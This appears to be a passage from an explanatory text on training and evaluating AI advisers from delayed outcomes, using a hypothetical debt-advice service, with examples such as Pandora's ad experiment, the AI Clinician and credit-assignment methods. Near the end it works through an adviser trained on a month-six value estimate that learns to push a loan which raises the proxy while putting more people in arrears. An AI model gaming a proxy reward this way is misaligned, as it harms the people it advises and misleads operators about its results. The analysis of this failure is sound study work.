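If a lottery decides which version each volunteer gets, steady incomes will be about equally common in both groups, and so will every other cause of arrears, including unmeasured ones. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and the standard error allows for it. The service has to compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they followed the advice. If it compares only those who did, the confounding returns, because the two versions may persuade different kinds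 of people.

People can still drop out before the final check. Suppose 30% of volunteers are in arrears under each version, and 90% respond to the check, except that only 80% of those in arrears under the second version do, perhaps because that version left them feeling ashamed. Among those who respond, 30% are then in arrears under the first version and 27.6% under the second, so the second appears 2.4 points better when it isn't. Taking arrears from creditors' records would avoid the problem, because those records don't depend on a reply.

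Random assignment also gives an answer only for the people and conditions of the experiment, so a later change in interest rates can still make it outdated. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They note that the mix of users changes as new people join, and that short experiments include too many of the most active users. The product often changes during long experiments. Even a small change to a language model's instructions halfway through the year would mix the effects of two versions in one outcome.

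Finally, users can affect one another. Suppose a creditor agrees to a fixed number of payment freezes a month. If one version gets more of its users to apply, fewer freezes are left for users of the other. The experiment will then overstate the benefit of giving everyone the better version, since the total number of freezes wouldn't rise. If volunteers pass on good advice to friends assigned the other version, the experiment will understate the benefit. To limit this, the service could assign whole towns to one version or the other, but people in the same town share employers and face similar rents, so 100,000 people in 200 towns provide much less evidence than 100,000 people assigned one by one.

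### A direct test of observational methods

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a randomized experiment long enough to compare late outcomes with the estimates statisticians would otherwise have used. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. Pandora randomly assigned them to nine groups and a control group. The nine groups heard three, four or six commercial breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two advertisements per break.

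Listeners didn't always hear the intended number of advertisements, because Pandora sometimes had no suitable one to play. The researchers therefore compared the averages of whole groups. The group with the fewest advertisements heard 2.7 an hour and ended up listening 1.8% more than the control group. The group with the most heard 5.0 an hour and listened 2.9% less. Across all groups, each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. The researchers counted people who had left Pandora as listening for zero hours, so their departure didn't distort the calculation.

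Goli and colleagues then pretended that the experiment had not taken place, and estimated the same effect from the 18 million control listeners alone.

| Method | Change in listening per extra advertisement per hour |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | −2.1% |
| Plain correlation | −3.5% |
| Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between cities and age groups | −11.5% |
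| Following the same listeners over time | −6.6% |

The last method covers only people who were already listening before the experiment, and for them the randomized experiment found an effect of −2.3%. All four observational methods exaggerated the effect, and the more sophisticated ones exaggerated it more than the plain correlation did. Without the experiment, a statistician would probably have assumed that the adjusted estimates were more accurate than the plain correlation.

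For paid subscriptions, the observational estimates even had the wrong sign. They implied that more advertisements reduced subscriptions to the ad-free version, but in the experiment each extra advertisement per hour raised the share of subscribers by about 0.14 percentage points.

Goli and colleagues think much of the error came from limits on how often one person may hear the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours use up the advertisements available to them and then hear fewer, so advertising reduces listening, but heavy listening also reduces advertising. Standard adjustments failed even though Pandora's own software had decided which advertisements to play, so an organisation that knows less about why its users received what they did should expect no better results.

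The experiment also had to be long because the effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening again took more than a year to settle, but subscriptions settled in under six months. So the right waiting time can differ between two outcomes of the same change.

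### Reusing the outcomes of an older version

An experiment can compare only versions that the service has released. To judge a new version before releasing it, the service could use off-policy data, here the recorded conversations of an older version. The usual method is importance weighting, which gives each recorded outcome the weight

weight = probability of the action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old policy

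Suppose the old adviser proposed a strict or a lenient repayment plan with equal probability, and the new one would propose the lenient plan 85% of the time. Outcomes after a lenient proposal get a weight of 0.85 ÷ 0.5, or 1.7, and outcomes after a strict proposal get 0.3. The weighted average estimates how people would have fared with the new adviser. When an episode contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights for each decision.

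The method works only if the old policy sometimes did whatever the new one would do. Even then, unequal weights make the estimate less precise, as if there were fewer records. The effective number of records is roughly the actual number divided by the mean of the squared weights. For the two repayment plans, this mean is (1.7² + 0.3²) ÷ 2, or about 1.5. If each of ten conversations contains such a choice, the mean squared weight for the episode is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so 100,000 records are equivalent to only about 1,700. The smallest change the service could detect would then be about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 in a randomised experiment with 100,000 people. Precision falls this much because a few people dominate the average. Only about 98 of the 100,000 would have received the lenient plan all ten times, but together they would carry a fifth of the total weight.

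The loss is far worse if every token counts as a decision. An adviser that writes 1,000 tokens in each of ten conversations makes 10,000 decisions per person. With a mean squared weight of 1.001 for each token, 100,000 records would have an effective sample size below five. Developers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases it towards the old policy. They can also count only a few larger decisions, such as the type of plan, or keep each new version of the adviser close to the last.

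Importance weighting has one advantage when the records come from the service's own adviser. The adviser may have proposed strict plans mostly to people in deep trouble, but its choice could depend only on the conversation and any other information it received. If the service stored all of that information and the probability of each reply, no hidden cause can have influenced the adviser's choice. Hidden causes could still have influenced whether people followed the advice, because that was their own decision.

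### The AI Clinician

Hospital records are a harder case because doctors act on information that the records leave out. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the AI Clinician, a proof of concept that researchers at Imperial College London trained on such records. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments.

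*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on data from 17,083 intensive care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states. The system learned which doses to recommend in each state, and its reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

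In the fifth of the data that the developers kept for validation, mortality, including at 90 days, was significantly lower among patients whose doctors had given the doses that the AI Clinician would have recommended. The doctors had never seen the recommendations and matched them only by coincidence, so this is another comparison of followers with non-followers. It doesn't support the conclusion that a review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, draws from it, that such dosing improves outcomes far more than a doctor's lifetime of experience.

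According to *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Raghu and colleagues plotted mortality for a similar system against the gap between the dose it recommended and the dose doctors gave, and found that mortality was lowest where there was no gap. But doctors may depart from ordinary doses mainly when a patient is doing badly, for reasons that 750 states are too coarse to capture. A rule that always recommended the ordinary dose would then produce much the same plot, even if it never helped anyone.

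Importance weighting is the more principled way to judge a learned treatment policy. *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) used a form of it for a policy trained to maximise 90-day survival with data from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The study used four-hour steps until 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so there were at least twelve decisions. If the mean squared weight were 1.5 per decision, twelve decisions would reduce 17,083 patients to an effective sample size of about 130.

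The real loss may be larger, because learned policies can differ a lot from what doctors do. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither treatment about a quarter of the time and avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, while every learned policy withheld treatment less often. Suppose a policy allows one combination of doses in each state, and doctors gave that combination half of the time. Only one patient in 4,096 would have received the policy's choice twelve times in a row, which is about four patients out of 17,083. The weights also depend on an estimate of how likely each doctor was to choose each dose, which will be wrong wherever the doctor saw something that the records omit. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) still described evaluation as a severe challenge for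 the whole approach, and proposed another way of weighting the records.

Later work tested how the AI Clinician's recommendations affected doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios, but not whether patients would live longer. A randomised trial of manageable size could answer that question. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital. With p at 0.4, the sample-size rule gives about 1,500 patients per arm to detect a fall in mortality of 5 percentage points, and 9,600 to detect a fall of 2.

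### Outcomes that have not arrived yet

So far every outcome has been known. A service that retrains while some outcomes are still pending has to decide how to count them, and the obvious choices are wrong. Suppose the debt service also rewards the adviser when a person pays off an overdue bill. Under both the old and the new version, 60% of people will eventually pay, after six months on average. The service has followed users of the old version for twelve months and of the new one for three. If the chance of payment stays constant over time for those who will pay but haven't yet, 52% of the old version's users have paid so far and 24% of the new version's. A system that counts everyone who hasn't paid yet as a failure will learn to avoid the new version, although the two are equally good.

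Leaving out the people who haven't paid doesn't help, because everyone who remains then counts as a success. The error is reversed for bad events. If the service counted new arrears as they occurred, the latest version would look best only because its users had the least time to fall behind.

The safest solution is to score everyone at the same age, as the service does with its twelve-month check, and to leave out everyone who joined too recently, including those whose outcome is already known. Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to use the recent cases as well in 2014, for online advertising, where a purchase may follow a click by days or weeks. His method estimates both the probability p that the event will ever happen and the rate λ at which it happens, which is 1 divided by the average delay. A person who pays after t months contributes the probability density

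p × λ × e^(−λt)

and a person who has not paid after s months contributes the probability

(1 − p) + p × e^(−λs)

The first part of the second expression covers people who will never pay, and the second part covers those who will pay later. Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that make the full set of records most probable. Both values can depend on the person and the advice. In the example, the model would give someone who hasn't paid after three months a 48% chance of paying eventually, instead of treating them as a failure.

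The model doesn't remove the need to wait, however. After three months, a payment rate of 24% fits a version under which 60% of people will pay after six months on average, and equally fits one under which only 35% will pay, but after 2.7 months on average. The exact payment dates help to separate the two, though only weakly at first. Assuming that delays are the same as under the old version could mislead the service. If the new version got the same 60% of people to pay, but in half the time, the service would conclude that 96% were going to pay.

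## Dividing the credit among earlier decisions

After the twelve-month check, the debt service has only one number to cover each volunteer's ten conversations. The second may have persuaded the person to open their letters, and the fifth may have ended in a plan they couldn't afford, while the other eight made no difference. To work out which conversations helped, the service can wait for many real outcomes and analyse them together.

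### Crediting every decision with the whole result

The simplest way to train on outcomes is the plain policy gradient. After each episode, it adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ gₜ

Here R is the outcome reward, b is a baseline (usually the average reward), and gₜ is the change in the parameters that would make decision t more likely. If the average reward is 0.7, each of the ten conversations with a person who stays out of arrears gets a credit of +0.3, and each of the ten with a person in arrears gets −0.7. The unaffordable plan therefore gets the same credit as the opened letters.

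This still works on average, because the adviser's choices vary from person to person. Good outcomes follow a useless remark no more often than usual, so the credit and blame it receives cancel out over many episodes. They follow a helpful remark slightly more often, so the adviser slowly becomes more likely to make it. The difficulty is that this takes a large number of episodes.

Suppose the adviser can be brisk or patient, chooses at random, and follows the same rule in all ten conversations, so that one parameter controls them all. Patience matters only in the first conversation, where it reduces arrears by 2 percentage points. An experiment on the first conversation alone would need about 16,800 people by the sample-size rule. The policy gradient adds up ten terms, and each of the nine irrelevant ones contributes as much random variation as the first, so the variance of the update is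 ten times as large. The service therefore needs about 168,000 people, or 20 months of recruitment.

A longer horizon doesn't always increase the number of people needed this much. If patience helped by 2 points in every conversation, the useful part of the update would also be ten times as large, and about 1,700 people would be enough. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. But Zhang also warns that no such multiplier holds universally, because the variance depends on the baseline and on how the decisions are correlated. The patience example supports this warning, since its two versions have the same horizon but one needs 100 times as many people as the other.

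### What discounting costs

A discount factor below 1 reduces a decision's credit for a reward with each step between them. When rewards arrive throughout a task, this reduces noise, because a decision gets little credit for distant rewards that it probably didn't affect. But it also gets little credit for distant rewards that it did affect. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. Discounting also changes the goal, since an immediate reward of 1 counts for more than a reward of 2 after 70 steps.

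If each conversation with the debt adviser counts as one decision, the first conversation keeps 91% of its credit with a factor of 0.99. If each token counts as a decision, that credit falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, because the first conversation ends 9,000 tokens before the last one does. Keeping half of the credit over that distance would require a factor of about 0.99992, which discounts so little that it removes hardly any noise.

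Discounting also gives more credit to decisions made closer to the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues give a simple example in which the first action alone determines the outcome, but discounting gives it the least credit and gives the last, irrelevant action the most. Debt advice might have the same problem if much depends on whether people open their letters in the first week.

### Randomising each conversation separately

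With only ten decisions, the service can measure their effects directly. Suppose it writes two versions of each conversation and tosses a coin for every person before every conversation. To judge the fifth conversation, it compares the 50,000 people who had one version with the 50,000 who had the other. The coin tosses for the other nine conversations are independent of this one, so on average they affect both groups equally. The service can detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points in each of the ten conversations, which is as precise as spending the whole cohort on one of them. (With ten tests, the chance that at least one useless change passes as a real one rises from 5% to about 40%.)

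These ten numbers describe the adviser fully only if the effects are additive, meaning that a better fifth conversation helps by the same amount whatever happened in the others. Suppose a strict repayment plan reduces arrears by 4 points among people who have listed all their debts and increases them by 4 points among people who haven't. If the coin tosses put half of the volunteers in each situation, the comparison will show an average effect of zero.

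Ten conversations with two versions each have 1,024 possible combinations, which leaves about 98 people per combination. The standard error of the arrears rate in a group of 98 is 4.6 points. Even if every combination had a true arrears rate of 30%, the lowest observed rate would be around 16% by chance. A sensible compromise is to look only for interactions between pairs of conversations. There are 45 pairs, and the service can detect an interaction of about 1.6 points in each, so it would easily find the 8-point difference in the strict plan's effect.

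### Redistributing a known result

Tossing a separate coin for each decision is impractical when there are thousands of them. Return redistribution instead trains a model on completed episodes to learn which moments changed the likely result. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that several language-model methods now build on. A neural network goes through the record of an episode and predicts the final reward after each step. Each decision's credit is the resulting change in the prediction.

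For one volunteer who stayed out of arrears, the result might look like this.

| Moment | Predicted chance of no arrears | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | 0.70 | |
| After conversation 2, when the person opens their letters | 0.76 | +0.06 |
| After conversation 5, when they agree to an unaffordable plan | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| Twelve-month check, with no arrears | 1.00 | +0.34 |

The credits add up to 0.30, the difference between the actual reward and the 0.70 expected at the start. The unaffordable plan gets a negative credit although the person did well in the end, and the largest share goes to events after the last conversation.

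Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same however the method spreads the reward over an episode, as long as the total is unchanged. Poor predictions therefore only slow training, provided that training still counts the credits that come after each decision. With ideal predictions, those later credits average zero, so training can use each decision's own credit alone.

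Dividing the credit could greatly reduce the number of people needed to detect an effect. If a typical conversation moves the predicted chance by 5 points, the variance of its credit is 0.05², or 0.0025, compared with 0.21 for the final outcome. Detecting a 2-point effect would then take about 100 people in each arm instead of 8,400. But this assumes that the predictions are right, and the network has to learn them from the same 100,000 noisy outcomes. If it hasn't learned that lenient plans work better than strict ones, the credits won't reflect the difference. Predictions also change because of news that the conversation didn't cause. If someone mentions a new job in the sixth conversation, that conversation gets the credit, and only averaging over many people removes the error.

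A network can also predict the result from the latest situation alone, so the actions that led there get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". In the debt service, a summary of the person's finances after the tenth conversation might predict arrears so well that the network never learns what the second conversation contributed.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than methods that average complete results, and exponentially faster than several other standard methods. On Atari games, it improved the scores of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, most clearly in games with delayed rewards. In both cases a computer could easily generate new episodes, so these results are only weak evidence of how RUDDER would perform for a service with a fixed number of outcomes a year.

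*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) summarises the simpler versions that followed. One fits a reward for every step so that the sum matches the result as closely as possible. Another gives every step an equal share. A compromise fits rewards for a random selection of steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

### Reasoning back from the outcome

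Hindsight credit assignment starts from what happened and estimates how likely each earlier action was, given that outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed it because existing methods relied mainly on crude features such as time to decide which actions deserved credit. Let π be the probability that the policy chooses an action in a given situation, and h the probability that it had chosen that action, given what followed. The method multiplies later rewards by

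h ÷ π

Suppose the debt adviser proposes a strict or a lenient plan with equal probability, and 52% of the people who stay out of arrears had been offered the lenient one. The ratio for the lenient plan is 0.52 ÷ 0.5, or 1.04. Multiplying that by the average reward of 0.7 gives an expected reward of about 0.73. For the strict plan, the ratio is 0.96 and the expected reward is about 0.67. If the adviser also chose at random between two greetings that had no effect on arrears, both would have a ratio of 1, and training would not favor either.

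By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to comparing the arrears rates after the two plans, so it has no advantage when there is only one decision. It should help in long episodes, where a model of h could learn that many actions are irrelevant and stop them adding noise. But *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the true value of h is usually unknown. The model therefore has to be trained, and a difference between 50% and 52% is hard to learn from limited data.

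Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on illustrative tasks. Two years later, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still described the method as largely theoretical, demonstrated only on very simple problems whose situations can all be listed in a table. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) adds that a learner often has to assign credit from a single episode, even though the same actions might have led to a different result by chance. The debt service has this problem with every volunteer because it sees each person's year only once.

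### Comparing with what would have happened

A counterfactual comparison changes one decision, keeps everything before it the same, and measures the difference:

credit = reward after the actual decision − reward after a substitute

According to Zhang, this average difference is an unbiased estimate of the causal effect if the experimenter restores the same situation before each run, takes one of the two actions, and lets the same policy continue. The effect depends on the substitute action, so a repayment plan may look excellent compared with no plan but poor compared with a different plan.

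If the situation can't be restored and the decision wasn't made at random, it may be impossible to tell from the records even whether the decision helped or harmed, as Zhang proves with a small example. In a version adapted to debt advice, human counsellors recommend plan A to callers who sound calm and plan B to callers who sound worried. Half of the callers are calm, the transcripts don't record tone of voice, and nobody ends up in arrears. The records would look like this if plan A worked for everyone and plan B only for worried callers, which would make plan A 50 percentage points better on average. They would look the same if plan B worked for everyone and plan A only for calm callers, which would make plan A 50 points worse. The debt service can avoid this problem with its own adviser, which sees only the text and can choose at random.

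Changing one decision at a time can also mislead when decisions interact. If either of two conversations would have been enough to keep someone out of arrears, removing just one changes nothing, and both get zero credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each decision's contribution over every possible order of adding the decisions. An exact calculation for ten conversations requires the result for each of the 1,024 subsets, so practical methods use a sample.

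SHARP, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, applies this idea to teams of cooperating language models. Its reported average improvements were 23.7% over single-model baselines and 14.1% over multi-model ones. Its reward also included a separate term for tool use, so some of the improvement may not come from dividing the credit.

### Credit in language-model training

To train language models on mathematics and programming, developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and every token in an answer receives the same credit:

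credit = score of this answer − average score of the group

If two of eight answers are right, every token in a right answer gets +0.75 and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.25, even those in correct steps. The debt service can't form such groups because it has only one outcome per person. With a group of one, the score equals the average, so the credit is always zero. The service would have to use the average for similar people as its baseline.

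Zhang considers one score per answer workable for reasoning problems, where an answer runs from about 500 to 30,000 tokens, but inadequate for agents that use tools over many turns. Such an agent may take 10 to more than 100 turns and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. If it fails because of one wrong command at the third turn, the dozens of sensible commands that follow receive the same penalty. Agents trained with the RAGEN system settled into repeating safe actions, which its developers called an "echo trap".

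One way to divide the credit is to score each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct, on mathematics problems. They trained it either on whether the final answers were right (outcome supervision) or on people's judgements of every reasoning step (process supervision). Process supervision gave results about 8% better. But people had to check every step, which is possible in mathematics because each step either follows from the last or doesn't.

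Nobody can check a step this way in debt advice. A rater who scores the fifth conversation before the outcome is known has to forecast that outcome, and the forecast has all the problems of immediate ratings. Zhang found the same obstacle with agents, because whether asking the user for clarification was useful depends on what happens afterwards.

Another approach is to train only on the decisions that seem to matter most. A method called CARL picks those where the model was most uncertain about what to do. It performed as well as training on every decision, with 72% fewer updates. This reduced the computation needed but not the number of outcomes. Uncertainty is also a poor guide to importance if the adviser confidently makes the same mistake with everyone.

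### Resampling from a saved state

The most direct way to score a step is to go back to it and try again. VinePPO, another method in Zhang's survey, has the model finish a solution from intermediate points, several times each. The share of successful continuations estimates the chance of success from that point. If this share drops from 60% before a step to 20% after it, the step was probably a mistake. The checker needs to judge only the final answers, not the steps. Retrying a mathematics problem takes only computing time, which grows with the number of points multiplied by the number of continuations.

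Resampling requires restoring an earlier situation, and even a text-only model may not return to exactly the same one. According to Zhang, feeding the text back into the model can give slightly different results from resuming its saved internal state, so researchers should repeat identical runs to measure this noise. Resampling a software agent requires a copy of its whole environment, which can take seconds or minutes to reset. Web pages may have changed since the first run, and a person will not give the same replies twice.

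A debt advice service can save the transcript of a conversation, but it can't restore the borrower's job, health or bank balance to what they were at the time. To tell a 70% chance of staying out of arrears from a 72% chance, it would need about 8,400 continuations from each of the two points being compared, and each continuation would require the same person to live through the same months again. Some recent methods use a language model to predict how the conversation would have continued after a different reply. Zhang points out that this measures only the model's predictions unless someone checks them against real restarts. For debt advice, the only available check is to assign real people to different replies at random.

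### How well researchers have tested these methods

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose new ways to assign credit. In a detailed audit of 42 of these 56, 40 compared their method with training on one score per episode, and 39 tested what happened without the new credit rule. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget of the comparison, so some of the gains reported in the others could have come from those differences.

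Only ten of the 42 papers Zhang audited repeated the training to see how much the results varied by chance, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning results are often sensitive to small changes in settings, as Pignatelli and colleagues note. Zhang did not pick the papers at random, and the audit checked what they reported rather than how good the research was. Still, a claim that a new credit rule improves results by a few per cent deserves little confidence without repeated runs.

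Zhang also found no systematic answer to whether computation is better used to run more episodes or to assign credit more finely within each one. The choice is probably easier for the debt service than for most laboratories. Computation can't give it more outcomes, so almost any amount that helps it learn more from the 100,000 it has is likely to be worthwhile.

### Whether outcomes alone make learning harder

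Researchers have long assumed that learning from final outcomes needs far more data than learning from a reward at every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenge this for learning from existing records. They fit a reward for each step so that the sum over an episode matches its known total, then use the fitted rewards as if someone had observed them. For a new policy, the error in its estimated value is at most of order

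H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ n)

Here H is the number of decisions in an episode, n the number of episodes, M the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage by comparing how often the new and old policies reach each situation and take each action there. It is the largest ratio of the new policy's frequency to the old policy's.

Suppose the old debt adviser chose a strict or lenient style with equal probability in each conversation, and the new one is always lenient. The new adviser is twice as likely to be lenient in any given conversation, so C is about 2 if both advisers lead people into similar situations. The usual analysis compares whole episodes instead. In an episode of ten conversations, the new adviser is always lenient throughout, while the old one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being so, which makes the ratio 1,024.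 This ratio doubles with each additional conversation, which is why outcome supervision seemed so much harder.

The theorem is surprising because a total can be right even when the fitted rewards behind it are wrong, for example if they give the third conversation too much credit and the eighth too little. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't cancel consistently if people reach the same situation by different routes. Two people may have had different third conversations but be in the same position by the eighth. The same error in the eighth conversation can't cancel two different errors in the third, so at least one person's total will be wrong.

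This argument assumes that the situation captures everything relevant about the past. For a language model that works token by token, the situation is normally the complete text so far, so different routes never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole episodes. The theorem would help the debt service only if a few facts about each person, such as income, debts and unopened letters, could summarise their position without losing anything that affects arrears. The number of conversations, H, also matters, because with ten conversations H³ is 1,000, and the guarantee may require 1,000 times as many episodes as for a single conversation.

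When the learner can choose what to try next, how much harder it is to learn from outcomes alone depends on the problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns only from outcomes and needs at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable method with a reward at every step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This holds if one fixed collection of situations and actions could reasonably cover everything that any candidate policy might do. They also found that fitting the step rewards first and exploring afterwards can be a mistake, because the learner may get stuck where new episodes no longer correct the fitted rewards.

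But a short horizon doesn't guarantee that outcomes alone will be enough. Chen and colleagues also construct a problem with only two decisions in which outcome supervision is exponentially worse. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers through a simple formula. A learner given both rewards separately needs on the order of d² ÷ ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy, while one given only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with d, even for an accuracy of 0.1. Leaving out constants, for d = 20 and ε = 0.1 that is 40,000 episodes against 485 million. Adding the rewards together obscures the simple pattern that made them easy to learn separately, and the problem lacks the good coverage that could make up for this.

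Jia and colleagues also prove that training can score each action by how much it changes the expected outcome without altering which policy is best. Training may go wrong if it uses the expected outcome itself as the score. Suppose people start with a 70% chance of avoiding arrears. One adviser keeps them cheerful, and their chance is 75% after each of the first nine conversations but 65% after the tenth. Another begins with the unpleasant letters, and the chance is 65% after each of the first nine conversations and 80% after the tenth. Adding up the chances after each conversation gives the first adviser 7.40 and the second 6.65. Adding up the changes instead gives −0.05 and +0.10, which puts the better adviser ahead.

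## Using a learned value function instead of waiting

The methods for dividing credit all start from a known outcome. A value function is a learned estimate of expected future reward given the present situation, so it is available before the outcome is known. The debt service could use a person's situation at month six to estimate their chance of being out of arrears at month twelve, and retrain on that estimate. The risk depends mainly on whether the service also trains on the real outcome once it arrives.

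### How an estimate can stand in for an outcome

Let V(s) be the average final reward of people who are in situation s and continue with the same adviser. The situation is whatever the service records about a person, such as income, debts and missed payments. Suppose that 60% of people are up to date with their payments at month six, and that 90% of these are out of arrears at month twelve. Of the 40% who are behind at month six, 40% are out of arrears at month twelve. V is then 0.9 for people who are up to date and 0.4 for people who are behind. At sign-up it is

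0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7

The value of a situation is always the average value of the situations that follow it, plus any reward received on the way. Temporal-difference learning uses this to correct the estimates. Each time someone moves from situation s to situation s′ and the system receives a reward r, it computes the error

δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount factor, and then changes V(s) by a small fraction of δ. The debt service gives no reward before month twelve and has no need to discount, so at month six δ is just the new estimate minus the old one. For someone who is up to date, that is 0.9 − 0.7, or +0.2. If the fraction is a tenth, the estimate for similar people at sign-up rises to 0.72, although nobody knows yet how this person's year will end. Training on a model's own estimate of future reward, instead of waiting for the reward, is known as bootstrapping.

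The same δ can serve as the credit for the adviser's decisions, as the change in prediction did in return redistribution.

With bootstrapping, the second version of the adviser would still launch in month 13, because the figures of 0.9 and 0.4 have to come from people who have completed all twelve months. Later versions could follow in months 20, 27 and 34, so three years would allow four rounds of feedback instead of two. The estimates also have a lower variance than the outcomes (0.06 compared with 0.21). If the estimates are right, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2,400 people per arm instead of 8,400.

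Most language-model systems that have a value function combine its estimates with the real outcome. Without discounting, the credit for decision t is

δₜ + λ × δₜ₊₁ + λ² × δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, only the next estimate counts. If λ is 1, the estimates in between cancel out and leave R − V(s), where R is the actual outcome. Lower values of λ therefore mean more bootstrapping.

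### Baseline, shaping and replacement

A service that sets λ to 1 uses V(s) only as a baseline. It still waits twelve months, but compares each outcome with what it expected for that person instead of with the overall average. This reduces noise in the same way as adjusting for income and rent. It can't change which advice training favours on average, because the baseline is the same whichever advice the adviser gives. Even a bad baseline costs only precision. (The baseline for the fifth conversation must not use anything that happened after it, or it could subtract part of the effect that the service wants to measure.)

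Shaping adds extra rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from s to s′ has the form

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the situation. A value function is a natural choice. In the debt service, the adviser would receive Φ at month six minus Φ at sign-up, and at the end of the episode, where the potential is zero, it would lose the month-six amount again. The total is the real outcome minus Φ at sign-up, which no advice can affect.

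Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the problem. In one experiment, a simulated bicycle received a reward for progress towards its goal and no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. A potential would have subtracted as much reward for riding away as it added for riding back. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. Real outcomes can therefore correct a bad potential, just as they can correct a bad initial estimate.

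With replacement, the service rewards the adviser with V at month six and never counts the real outcome. The adviser is then rewarded for anything that raises the estimate, whether or not it keeps people out of arrears. Only replacement gives the adviser a new target to exploit, although a λ below 1 is a step towards it because part of the credit then comes from estimates.

### A loan that looks better at month six

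Suppose the adviser starts recommending a new loan that pays off a person's existing debts. Payments are low for the first six months and then rise sharply. The value function was trained only on data from people on ordinary repayment plans, and its only input is whether someone is up to date on payments.

| | Repayment plan | New loan |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date at month six | 60% | 80% |
| Average value estimate at month six | 0.70 | 0.80 |
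| Out of arrears at month twelve, among those up to date at month six | 90% | 65% |
| Out of arrears at month twelve, among those behind at month six | 40% | 40% |
| Out of arrears at month twelve, everyone | 70% | 60% |

If the adviser recommends each option to half of the volunteers, the average estimate at month six is 0.75. Under replacement, a person who is up to date earns the adviser a credit of 0.9 − 0.75, or +0.15, and a person who is behind earns it −0.35. The average credit is

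new loan: 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.35 = +0.05

repayment plan: 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.35 = −0.05

so each update makes the loan more likely. By the time the adviser recommends it to everyone, the average estimate has risen from 0.75 to 0.80, while the share of people who will be out of arrears has fallen from 65% to 60%. The operator would see a 5-point improvement. Compared with recommending the repayment plan to everyone, the loan puts another 10,000 people a year in arrears.

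Measured against the sign-up estimate of 0.70, the loan would receive these average credits under each use of the value function.

| Use | At month six | At month twelve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Shaping | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Replacement | +0.10 | none | +0.10 |

Shaping gives the right total, but only after a year. A service that retrained on the month-six credit alone would promote the loan until the correction arrived. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best once all the rewards are in, but the guarantee doesn't cover the versions of the service that people use before then.

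Retraining the value function on the first loan customers' outcomes may not solve the problem either. If half of the volunteers took the loan, about 76% of everyone who was up to date at month six would be out of arrears at month twelve. Replacing 0.9 with 0.76 gives an estimate of 0.69 for the loan and 0.61 for the repayment plan, so the loan still looks better. The service would have to record who had taken the loan and know that this mattered.

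### Critics in language-model training

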